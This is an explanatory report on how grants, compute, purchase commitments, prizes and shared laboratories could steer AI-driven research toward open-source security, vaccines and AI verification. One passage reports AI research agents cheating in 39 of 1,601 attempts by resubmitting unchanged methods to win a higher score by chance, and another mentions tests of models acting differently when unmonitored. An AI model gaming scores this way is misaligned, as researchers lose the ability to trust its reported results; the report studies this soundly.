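# Public and international mechanisms for directing automated research toward defensive public goods

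## What does it mean to direct automated research toward defensive public goods?

Governments use grants, public laboratories, prizes and promises to buy the result to fund research that markets leave undone. AI systems now do a growing share of research, and companies decide how most of that capacity is used. Directing automated research toward defensive public goods means using the same instruments to put more of that capacity into things that protect people whether or not they paid for them, such as vaccines, more robust software for internet infrastructure, and tools for checking compliance with agreements about AI.

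A recent case in software shows the problem. PHP is a three-decade-old programming language that may run up to 70% of the world's websites. It is open source, so anyone may use the code without paying its developers. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two flaws that, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

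AI tools had helped to find both flaws. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported them in August, and OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two in their own audits. But one of them had been known since an outside audit in 2024. According to Greig, the PHP security team could not settle on a fix after that audit, because each option risked breaking other people's software or opening a new weakness. The few developers who knew that part of the code well enough had other duties, so work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

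The foundation behind PHP is funded by donations and grants. It has one full-time employee, its director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. According to Barron's figures in The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, nearly twice as many proposed code changes are arriving as a year earlier, but the number of contributors has not risen to match. More money could have paid someone qualified to work through the 2024 trade-off, although it would not have made the trade-off easy.

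Libxml2, a software library that reads XML files, is a starker case of almost nobody paying. Apple, Google and Microsoft all build it into their products, yet *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports that the project had received about $11,000 in total by June 2025, including a single $10,000 donation from Google. Its unpaid maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, was spending several hours a week on security reports, some from firms that sent no fix. He stepped down that September. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Tom's Hardware) relays a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

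Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, wants corporations to contribute both money and people. That would help, but few companies have paid for repairs, mainly because every company that uses PHP benefits from a repair no matter who pays for it.

### What counts as automated, public and defensive

Automated research is research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of proposing, running and analysing studies, with or without human direction. The PHP audits fit this definition if a suspected flaw counts as a hypothesis and a working attack as the experiment that confirms it. Human maintainers led the development of the fixes, but the definition does not require AI systems to work alone.

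Research capacity is the chips, models, data, laboratories and people that together produce research. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much secure web traffic, shows why people matter as well as chips. Its team used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published vulnerability. An experienced engineer still had to read and answer the rest, and showing that a flaw is harmless can take longer than showing that it is dangerous. Using more chips to find flaws, without adding engineers to review the reports, therefore lengthens the queue.

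A public good benefits people who did not pay for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. A patch to PHP protects a hospital in Nairobi and a bookshop in Leeds equally, without either reducing the other's protection. Vaccines are only partly public goods. A dose can be used only once, but the knowledge of how to make it is not used up, and neither is the benefit unvaccinated people get from the slower spread of disease.

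A defensive technology lowers the chance or the harm of an attack, accident or epidemic more than it helps to cause one. Few technologies only defend. A program that finds software flaws, for example, helps whoever runs it. Shortly before the PHP patches came out, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, which sped up other people's attempts to build one. The PHP Foundation alleges that the security firm Chainguard then released software containing the fix before the agreed time, so attackers could study the fix while most users still lacked it. The same finding helped defenders and attackers in the same week, and the order in which people received it determined which side it helped more. Cisco's security researchers estimate that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get the patch.

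Figures from 2026 give some idea of how much software security work AI systems now do. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that dozens of the firm's engineers, working with OpenAI's models, found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 open-source projects in one week. By May, so many researchers were running the same AI tools on the Linux kernel and reporting the same flaws that its founder, Linus Torvalds, called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The strongest of these models belong to frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, and those firms choose who may use them. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. OpenAI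 has pledged $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, on terms it sets itself. The US government's response, Gold Eagle, began in July 2026 as a clearinghouse for receiving and patching vulnerabilities, and it draws on federal agencies' existing authorities and resources.

### Differential technology development

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave an early statement of the idea that people should speed up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they guard against. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop a feasible technology, but thought people could influence when different technologies arrive, and so their order. For example, he thought it would be better to have defences against molecular nanotechnology weapons before many independent powers had the weapons. He called this policy differential technological development.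 It meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues turned this into a principle for research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They ask funders to consider how each technology in a portfolio changes the risk from the others, since reviewing technologies one at a time misses those interactions. A funder can then change the relative timing of technologies by advancing one that makes a risky technology safer to operate, a separate one that limits its damage, or a less dangerous substitute, such as low-emission energy for coal. *Introducing the AI Objectives Institute's Research* applies their definition to AI.

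Bostrom suggested in 2019 that a world of cheap destructive technologies might need ubiquitous surveillance or a single dominant power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, regarded such remedies as dangerous in themselves. His programme, "d/acc" (the "d" stands for defensive, among other things), focuses mainly on building protections that work without central control.

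The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, accepts Buterin's basic logic but finds the original doctrine incomplete. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* argues that a policy concerned only with the risks of new technologies neglects the harm done when useful ones arrive late, such as continued deaths from malaria. The essay also distinguishes between software security and biology, two fields that defensive programmes tend to lump together. In software security, defenders can use a new capability about as quickly as attackers can, so speeding up defence may be enough. In parts of biology, the attacker has the advantage because a severe pandemic could spread faster than vaccines can be deployed, so IFP also wants controls, such as screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

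Reading "differential" as "fund the defence first" can lead funders to start too early. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, would be prohibitively expensive to apply to all critical infrastructure today. IFP thinks better coding models could suddenly make it affordable, in which case it makes more sense to spend money now on measuring progress and removing procurement obstacles.

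When Bostrom wrote, changing the order in which technologies arrived meant training specialists and building laboratories, which took years to have an effect. Researchers could not quickly switch between fields as different as virology and cryptography. General-purpose AI models make this less of a constraint, because the owner of a data centre can move chips from one task to another within days. Policy used to target a technology or a field of scientists. It can now also target computing capacity that somebody already owns and is using for something else.

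One caution is that defensive work still depends on people, who cannot be copied as models can. Trail of Bits got its fast first week partly by clearing its engineers' schedules. Anthropic likewise reported that Mythos Preview had made finding flaws far easier, and that the bottleneck was now the human work of sorting reports and designing and deploying patches. The security writer Bruce Schneier was less impressed, observing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch yet and that outsiders could not check the company's data. The other caution is that capacity that moves to defence in a week can leave just as quickly if its owner finds a more profitable use for it.

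### Vaccines, infrastructure software and AI verification

Vaccines protect against epidemics, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. People worry more about deliberate epidemics than they used to, because AI tools that speed up medicine could also help somebody design a pathogen. Much work remains even without that threat. Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker whom IFP cites, lists achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis, that together would save around 3.6 million lives a year.

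Secure infrastructure software protects against intrusion, sabotage and outages that spread from one shared component to everything built on it. By November 2026, the scare over PHP had been followed by similar ones over Java and the web server NGINX, according to the Politico reporting in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026). The public good is the repaired code running on people's machines, and a list of flaws is only a step toward it.

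AI verification means technical ways of checking what another party's AI chips are doing without seeing its secrets. If two countries agreed to limit the training of certain models, each would fear that the other was cheating, but neither would open its data centres to the other's inspectors. Verification tools make breaches easier to detect, and they also make it easier to reach agreements that would otherwise fail because neither side could check compliance. The nearest established research field is hardware security, which matters because a chip can't provide reliable evidence if its owner can secretly tamper with it. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, urged a US research effort in areas including hardware security.

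### Push, pull and the five mechanisms

Push funding is money or compute that the funder provides before the research is done, while pull funding is money that the funder promises in advance and pays only for a result. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one in four chance of working. A grant costs the funder $10 million whether or not the project works. A developer that has to find the $10 million itself has a one in four chance of collecting the promised payment, so it will start only if that payment is above $40 million. The developer goes ahead when *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the payment and *C* the cost.

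At that threshold, the funder's expected cost is the same under both, since a quarter of $40 million is $10 million. Real developers want extra to cover the risk and the possibility that the funder breaks its promise. To make a grant, the funder has to pick a good team and a sensible plan beforehand. It can promise payment for success while knowing little about either, but it has to describe success precisely enough for a judge to recognise it, and developers without savings or lenders cannot take part.

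PHP's 2024 audit, commissioned by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, was push funding. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that a tight budget confined the auditors to the most critical parts of the code. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each genuine flaw they report, are pull funding. When an AI tool writes a report for almost nothing, *C* in the inequality above is close to zero, and submitting is worthwhile even if *p* is tiny. Invalid reports earn no payment, but someone still has to read them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool cURL, ended its paid bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports.

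Five mechanisms recur in proposals to direct research capacity. A national research computer is a shared public facility; the US programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to compute, data and models. A compute grant gives recipients time on AI chips, or credit for cloud services and models, instead of cash. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a specified product, on set terms, if someone develops it. A prize pays for meeting a stated test. An international laboratory would be modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that its member states fund jointly.

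| Mechanism | What the funder supplies | When it pays | Who bears the risk of failure | Who chooses the research path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National research computer | Machines, data, models and support staff | Before and during the research | The funder | Researchers, once a panel grants them time |
| Compute grants and directed funding | Chip time, model credit or cash for a named problem | Before and during the research | Mostly the funder | The funder picks the problem, the recipient the method |
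| Advance market commitment | A binding promise to buy or subsidise a product | After the product meets its specification and buyers order it | The developer | The developer |
| Prize | A sum of money for passing a stated test | After judges confirm the result | The entrants | The entrants |
| International laboratory | Shared buildings, equipment and long-term staff | Every year, through member states' contributions | The member states | The laboratory's scientists and governing council |

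Governments often combine these. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, used market-shaping payments, government-wide coordination and faster regulatory review. IFP credits it with an mRNA vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed.

The main question with any of them is additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. In the summer of 2026 several well-equipped teams were scanning PHP on their own initiative, so a public grant for one more scan would have added almost nothing. A grant in 2024 that freed one core developer to work through the disputed fix might have added a great deal.

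## Why would companies leave this research undone?

Companies already pay for some defensive research, and in 2026 they paid for much more of it than before. A case for public direction therefore has to show what they would still neglect, and that governments could do something about it. The case needs four premises:

1. Defensive public goods are worth far more to society than a seller can collect for them.
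2. Cheaper research does not close that gap on its own.
3. Funders can tell defensive work from offensive work.
4. Public money adds to private effort and does not just replace it.

### Value that no seller can collect

Suppose that repairing a flaw in a shared software library costs 10, and that the repair is worth 1 to each of the 100 companies that use the library. The standard economic test for a public good adds up its benefits to everyone and compares the total with the cost. The good is worth providing if

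*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ > *C*

where each *b* is the benefit to one user and *C* is the cost. Here the benefits come to 100, so the repair would leave the users 90 better off between them. But a user deciding alone compares a cost of 10 with its own benefit of 1, and doesn't pay.

The users could split the bill at 0.10 each, but a user that refuses saves 0.10 and still gets the repair if the other 99 pay. An organiser could remove this incentive by cancelling the repair unless all 100 pay, but then a single user that doesn't respond would block the repair. If the organiser allows for a few non-payers, every user has a reason to be one of them. Selling the repair doesn't work well either, because open-source licences let the first buyer pass the patch on to everybody else.

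One large user can change the result. If the repair is worth 15 to a cloud company, that company will pay the full cost of 10 and the others will get the repair free. This helps explain why some open-source security work does happen. For example, Google has run OSS-Fuzz since 2016, according to the Atlantic Council. The service exposes bugs in critical projects by feeding them malformed input. But if the repair is worth only 9 to the cloud company and 1 to each of the other 99, nobody will pay for it, even though it is worth 108 in total.

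Vaccine makers can charge a buyer for the buyer's own protection, but not for the slower spread of disease that protects everyone else. Scientific data has a similar problem. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write in *Public Data for Health* that the OpenAI Foundation is giving grants for open datasets because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund some very valuable ones. Other examples from IFP are treatments that nobody can patent and AI systems that would automatically repeat published studies to check them.

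Comparing companies that repair their own code with volunteers who repair everyone's gives some evidence for the first premise. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers working through a slower disclosure process. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 flaws, and many of the 530 reports were recent. Still, the businesses had the staff to make repairs and benefited from making them.

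Governments face the same problem with each other, and nobody can tax them to solve it. Suppose two states would each gain 12 from an early-warning network for epidemics that costs 10 to build. Either would come out ahead by building it alone, but the builder nets 2 and the other state nets 12. Now suppose that each year of delay costs each state 1. A state that waits a year nets 11 if the other has built the network by then. If the other hasn't, the first state can build it then and net 1. With *q* as the chance that the other state pays during the year, waiting is better than building now when

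11*q* + 1(1 − *q*) > 2

which means whenever *q* is above one in ten. Both states can reason this way, and both can go without a network that either would gladly have bought. With twenty states that would each gain 2, none would build it alone even after waiting.

### Does cheaper research close the gap?

In the software example, it could. If AI tools cut the cost of the repair from 10 to 0.5, any one of the 100 users would gain by paying for it alone. Users might still wait for each other to pay, but one contributor would be enough. Something like this has already happened with the search for flaws. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects at its own expense. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

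But better AI also raises what the same chips can earn elsewhere. Suppose the repair takes 10 hours on a computing cluster, and commercial customers would pay $1 per hour. The owner gives up $10 to make the repair. With a model that does five times as much work per hour, the repair takes only 2 hours. But if customers will pay five times as much for each of these more productive hours, the owner still gives up 2 × $5 = $10, so the repair is no more attractive than before.

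Customers probably won't pay five times as much forever, because demand for any one service eventually runs out and companies keep building data centres. If the price of an hour only doubles, the owner gives up 4 and more repairs become worth making. The outcome depends on how much AI speeds up defensive work compared with whatever else the chip owner could sell. Competition pushes AI companies toward commercial work, and IFP warns that it could lead them to invest in more capable models rather than better monitoring and control.

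Some costs have little to do with computing. SecureBio, a US organisation that looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, has a laboratory that can process more than 80 samples a week. It has been running well below that capacity because of the price of supplies, including flow cells, the disposable devices in which a sequencing machine reads DNA. A better model for analysing the sequences doesn't make these supplies cheaper. Money is also needed to pay software maintainers for the time they spend on decisions such as which of two imperfect patches would break less of other people's software.

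Cheaper research also helps attackers, which makes defence more valuable. Defenders make more repairs, but more repairs also become worth making, so the amount of worthwhile work left undone could still grow.

The second premise is therefore weakest for work that is almost entirely computing, such as the scanning that companies already provide for free, and much stronger where laboratory supplies, clinical trials or experienced engineers account for most of the cost.

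### Telling defence from offence

Few technologies are purely defensive. The dual-use objection is that a programme meant to protect people might therefore speed up the threat if funders can't tell which projects mainly help defenders.

Pathogen prediction is probably the hardest case. A model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape existing immunity helps vaccine designers prepare, but it also gives someone who wants to cause an epidemic a list of mutations to try. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* acknowledges that the capabilities that help scientists understand disease and develop therapies also have implications for biological security. Restricting access helps, but a model or a list can leak, and nobody can recall it once it does.

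Funders can often get much of the protection another way. SecureBio's method reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it doesn't need a list of dangerous mutations. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* likewise says the OpenAI Foundation will give priority to defences that work whatever the pathogen is, and mentions strengthening technologies such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. An attacker learns very little from an air filter. But SecureBio also plans to test its own system for exploitable gaps, and a list of those would help an attacker until SecureBio closes them.

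In vulnerability discovery, defenders can control who learns about a flaw and when. Finders usually tell the maintainer privately and wait up to 90 days before publishing. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use it to check that they haven't changed since the hash was posted.

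Attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw it fixes. Suppose attackers would have found a flaw on their own in a year, and a defender finds it today. Users who install the patch within three months gain about nine months of safety. Users who never install it may be worse off, since attackers can now reach them sooner. A discovery protects more people if the funder also pays to get the patch installed.

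Another option is to remove exposed code without hunting for individual flaws. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic study that checked 25 projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, people who hadn't logged in could reach some 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature, even though it was off by default. The developers changed this in version 10.6, and about 20% of the code is now out of reach before login. This protects users from undiscovered flaws in that code and gives attackers much less help than a list of bugs would.

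AI safety research raises a different problem because it can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones, came partly out of safety research, and it made chatbots much easier to sell. Someone worried about the pace of AI development could reasonably argue that funding this kind of work speeds it up.

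However, companies have the most reason to fund safety research that makes their models more useful. A public funder loses little by leaving that research to them and paying for work with less commercial value, such as independent tests of whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is unmonitored. This choice helps avoid both the dual-use problem and duplication of company research.

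A more general reply is to judge projects by their effect on the balance between offence and defence. The funder estimates how much harm defenders could prevent with the result, then subtracts the harm attackers could add with it, leaving out any they could soon have done anyway. The funder would subtract little for a tool that attackers will have in three months regardless, but could subtract much more for a method that no attacker would have found for ten years.

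These estimates will often be poor. IFP calls the balance uncertain in both cybersecurity and biology and notes that nothing guarantees defence will keep up. Two competent panels could easily disagree about pathogen prediction. But a funder can spend its money well without settling every case. Air filtration, patches for known flaws and getting those patches installed are fairly clear cases, and they could absorb far more money than they get now. The third premise holds in this weaker form, so a funder has reason to leave the close cases alone unless it can control who gets the results.

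### What companies already pay for

Public money crowds out private money when companies spend less because of it. If companies cut their own spending on scanning software by $6 for every $10 the government spends on it, total spending rises by only $4. How likely this is depends partly on what companies are paying for.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In August it launched the Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes as a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. SecurityWeek reports that the $35 million is in Claude credits. According to Open Source For You, the fund will begin with a small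 number of larger pilot grants.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives verified defenders access to the company's security models. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion, which OpenAI wants recipients to use within six months of September. The company gives priority to water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States.

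The OpenAI Foundation is a separate charity that owns 26% of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion in March. The foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026. It has also pledged a combined $25 billion for health and AI resilience over "the years ahead", without giving a specific end date.

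| Programme | Amount | What recipients get | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits for Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Donations alongside Glasswing | $4 million | Money for open-source security organisations | Anthropic |
| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Claude credits | SecurityWeek |
| Joint grants through the Linux Foundation | $12.5 million | Money to help maintainers sort and fix reports | Atlantic Council |
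| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised model access, training and technical support | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | Grants, not yet final when the foundation announced them | Zaremba |
| OpenAI Foundation, health data | Over $125 million | Grants for open scientific datasets | Mahajan and Trefethen |

About $1.1 billion of this is mainly credits for access to the companies' own models. Roughly $270 million is cash, and much of the cash for health data has little to do with defence. Recipients can't use credits to pay a maintainer's salary. The company counts each credit at the price it would have charged, which may be well above what it costs to provide, and an unused credit costs it almost nothing.

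The results so far fit this pattern. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The number comes from a survey of a limited group of partners. Anthropic estimates, by its own extrapolation, that the true impact is at least five times higher. The survey figure doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

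Outsiders can follow the open-source part more closely on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon. Some have since been released, but new reports have kept arriving too.

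*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is much harsher. It counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and more than 1,600 marked as duplicates. It compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, which seems unfair, since maintainers can't fix what nobody has reported to them. Its complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, in some cases at the maintainers' request. cURL's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 such reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. This is only one project, but it suggests that the 94% figure doesn't apply to reports that skip the outside check.

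VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but the low number could also mean that private disclosure worked. The figure alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

These programmes are too new to show how companies would react if governments started paying for the same work. Crowding out seems most likely for scanning, which companies do partly to protect their own products and partly to show what their models can do. It seems less likely for repair work, because companies have spent little on it.

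Public money can also attract private money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up a research fund called The Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI's contribution helped bring the fund to more than £27 million. OpenAI said its money simply let the fund support more vetted projects. It might have spent the $7.5 million on safety research anyway, but it left the choice of projects to the institute. There also seem to be more applicants than private funders will support. In a separate grant round on making AI benefit everyone, OpenAI picked 14 organisations from more than 400 applications, according to Scientific American, though some of the rejected applications were presumably weak.

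### What the company programmes leave out

The largest shortage in software is of people to check reports and write repairs. The $12.5 million in joint grants directly funds this work, but OpenAI cites an estimate that open source underpins 70–90% of modern software, so the money has a lot to cover. Several proposed public programmes would pay for repairs.

Most of the programmes are also short. Daybreak's billion is meant to last until about March 2027, but water utilities will still have old control software after that. SecureBio received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. It says that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money, and it hopes the project will show governments and philanthropists what such a system would cost. Someone other than the private funder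 would have to pay to build that network and keep it running.

Access depends on the companies' choices and increasingly on the US government's. Daybreak starts with American organisations and is supposed to reach partner countries later. Anthropic and the US government together vet each organisation for the least restricted level of access to Anthropic's models, which covers tests of power grids and flight systems. A grid operator in a country that the US government distrusts would have trouble getting access, even if an attack on it would also cut power to neighbouring countries.

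Companies have a conflict of interest when they fund research that might count against them. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks and also takes the foundation's money for pathogen detection. It keeps the two teams under separate leadership and budgets, and the grant can pay only for detection. That is sensible, but SecureBio wouldn't need this arrangement if its funder had no stake in the results. The conflict is sharper in AI verification, because tools for checking how companies and countries use their chips could help enforce limits on the companies that funded the tools. Zaremba's essay supports public infrastructure for verifying that companies deploy models safely, but it doesn't mention checking compliance with agreements between countries.

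For vaccines, OpenAI mainly offers the use of a model. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is using OpenAI's life-sciences model to speed up vaccine development. One target is the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which has no licensed vaccine. In May 2026, the World Health Organization declared an outbreak of this strain in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an emergency. The model may help scientists choose a better vaccine candidate, but the coalition still needs money to test it in people and manufacture the doses.

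## Which parts of the work can automated research speed up?

Choosing a better candidate for an Ebola vaccine is an early step, and the testing that follows usually takes much longer. A funder who wants the vaccine sooner therefore needs to know which step is slow before deciding what to fund. If trials are the slow step, buying more chips to design candidates will mostly add to the number waiting for trials.

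### Working out the speed-up

Let *f* be the share of a project's total time spent on steps that AI systems can do, and *s* how many times faster they do them. If the whole project used to take 1 unit of time, the steps AI can't do still take 1 − *f*, and the rest now take *f*/*s*. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and first used it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

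Suppose two projects would each take ten years without AI, and AI does its share of the work ten times faster (*s* = 10).

Hypothetical A is mostly trials, and AI can do only a fifth of the work (*f* = 0.2). The speed-up is 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.22 times, so ten years of work would take about 8.2 years.

Hypothetical B is mostly computing, and AI can do 70% of the work (*f* = 0.7). The speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7 times, so ten years of work would take about 3.7 years.

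Better AI wouldn't speed up project A much more. Even if AI did its fifth of the work instantly, the project would take eight years. But if the funder halved the time spent on everything else and used no AI, the project would take six years.

Sometimes the funder causes the delay. IFP reports that American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant. If AI cut two years of research to ten weeks, a 20-month wait would take up nearly 90% of the time from application to result.

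### How much research can AI systems do?

Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 is about AI systems doing AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Both claims are self-reported, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had reached the research intern milestone. Agent workdays are also a poor measure of progress, because an agent can spend a day on useless work.

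OpenAI reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of its agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. It expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, as the formula would predict. IFP reports that independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August, although Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models set a higher trend.

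In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. Each kind already had public benchmarks, so the agents had a clear score to improve. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models did the research, so these results are also partly self-reported.

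For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the researchers couldn't see a score and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, every human idea scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities, which left the agents little to beat. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

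Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent six days to answer each, with $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The original authors graded the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

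The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But they were poor at deciding which experiments would settle the question. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better on one of the questions, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

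Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team have argued runaway AI self-improvement isn't close. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may well do better.

The main experiments in both studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the tasks probably explain most of the difference in results. Chen's agents could test an idea in half an hour and get a fairly trustworthy score, while Kirgis's agents had to work out for themselves what a good answer would look like. IFP similarly expects AI to speed up fields where data is plentiful, people can check solutions quickly, and new capabilities are easy to deploy.

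Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Adding more AI reviewers may not solve this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers, so adding a second AI reviewer helps less than adding a second person.

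### Vaccines

The 100 Days Mission, which the UK launched in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for first authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The G7 and G20 have endorsed this goal. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the release of the virus's genetic sequence. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), estimated that combining existing best practices would cut this to 250–300 days. To reach 100 days, developers would have to do much of the work before the outbreak.

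| Step | Planned or recent duration | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | About 5 weeks to adapt a prototype, in CEPI's plan | A tested prototype for a related virus |
| Animal studies | No separate time in the plan; COVID-19 developers ran some alongside human trials | Earlier data on the same type of vaccine |
| Human trials | About 8 weeks, in CEPI's plan | Volunteers, trial sites and time for immune responses to develop |
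| Approval | About 1 week for emergency use, in CEPI's plan | Regulators accepting immune responses as sufficient evidence |
| Manufacture | About 2 weeks for 620,000 doses of a new Ebola vaccine in 2026 | Factories already equipped for that type of vaccine |
| Delivery | No fixed time; the highest-risk groups come first | Supply, funding and health workers |

The plan's three timed steps add up to 14 weeks. If AI did the five weeks of design ten times faster, the total would fall to nine and a half weeks. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because somebody still has to make the first batch for testing.

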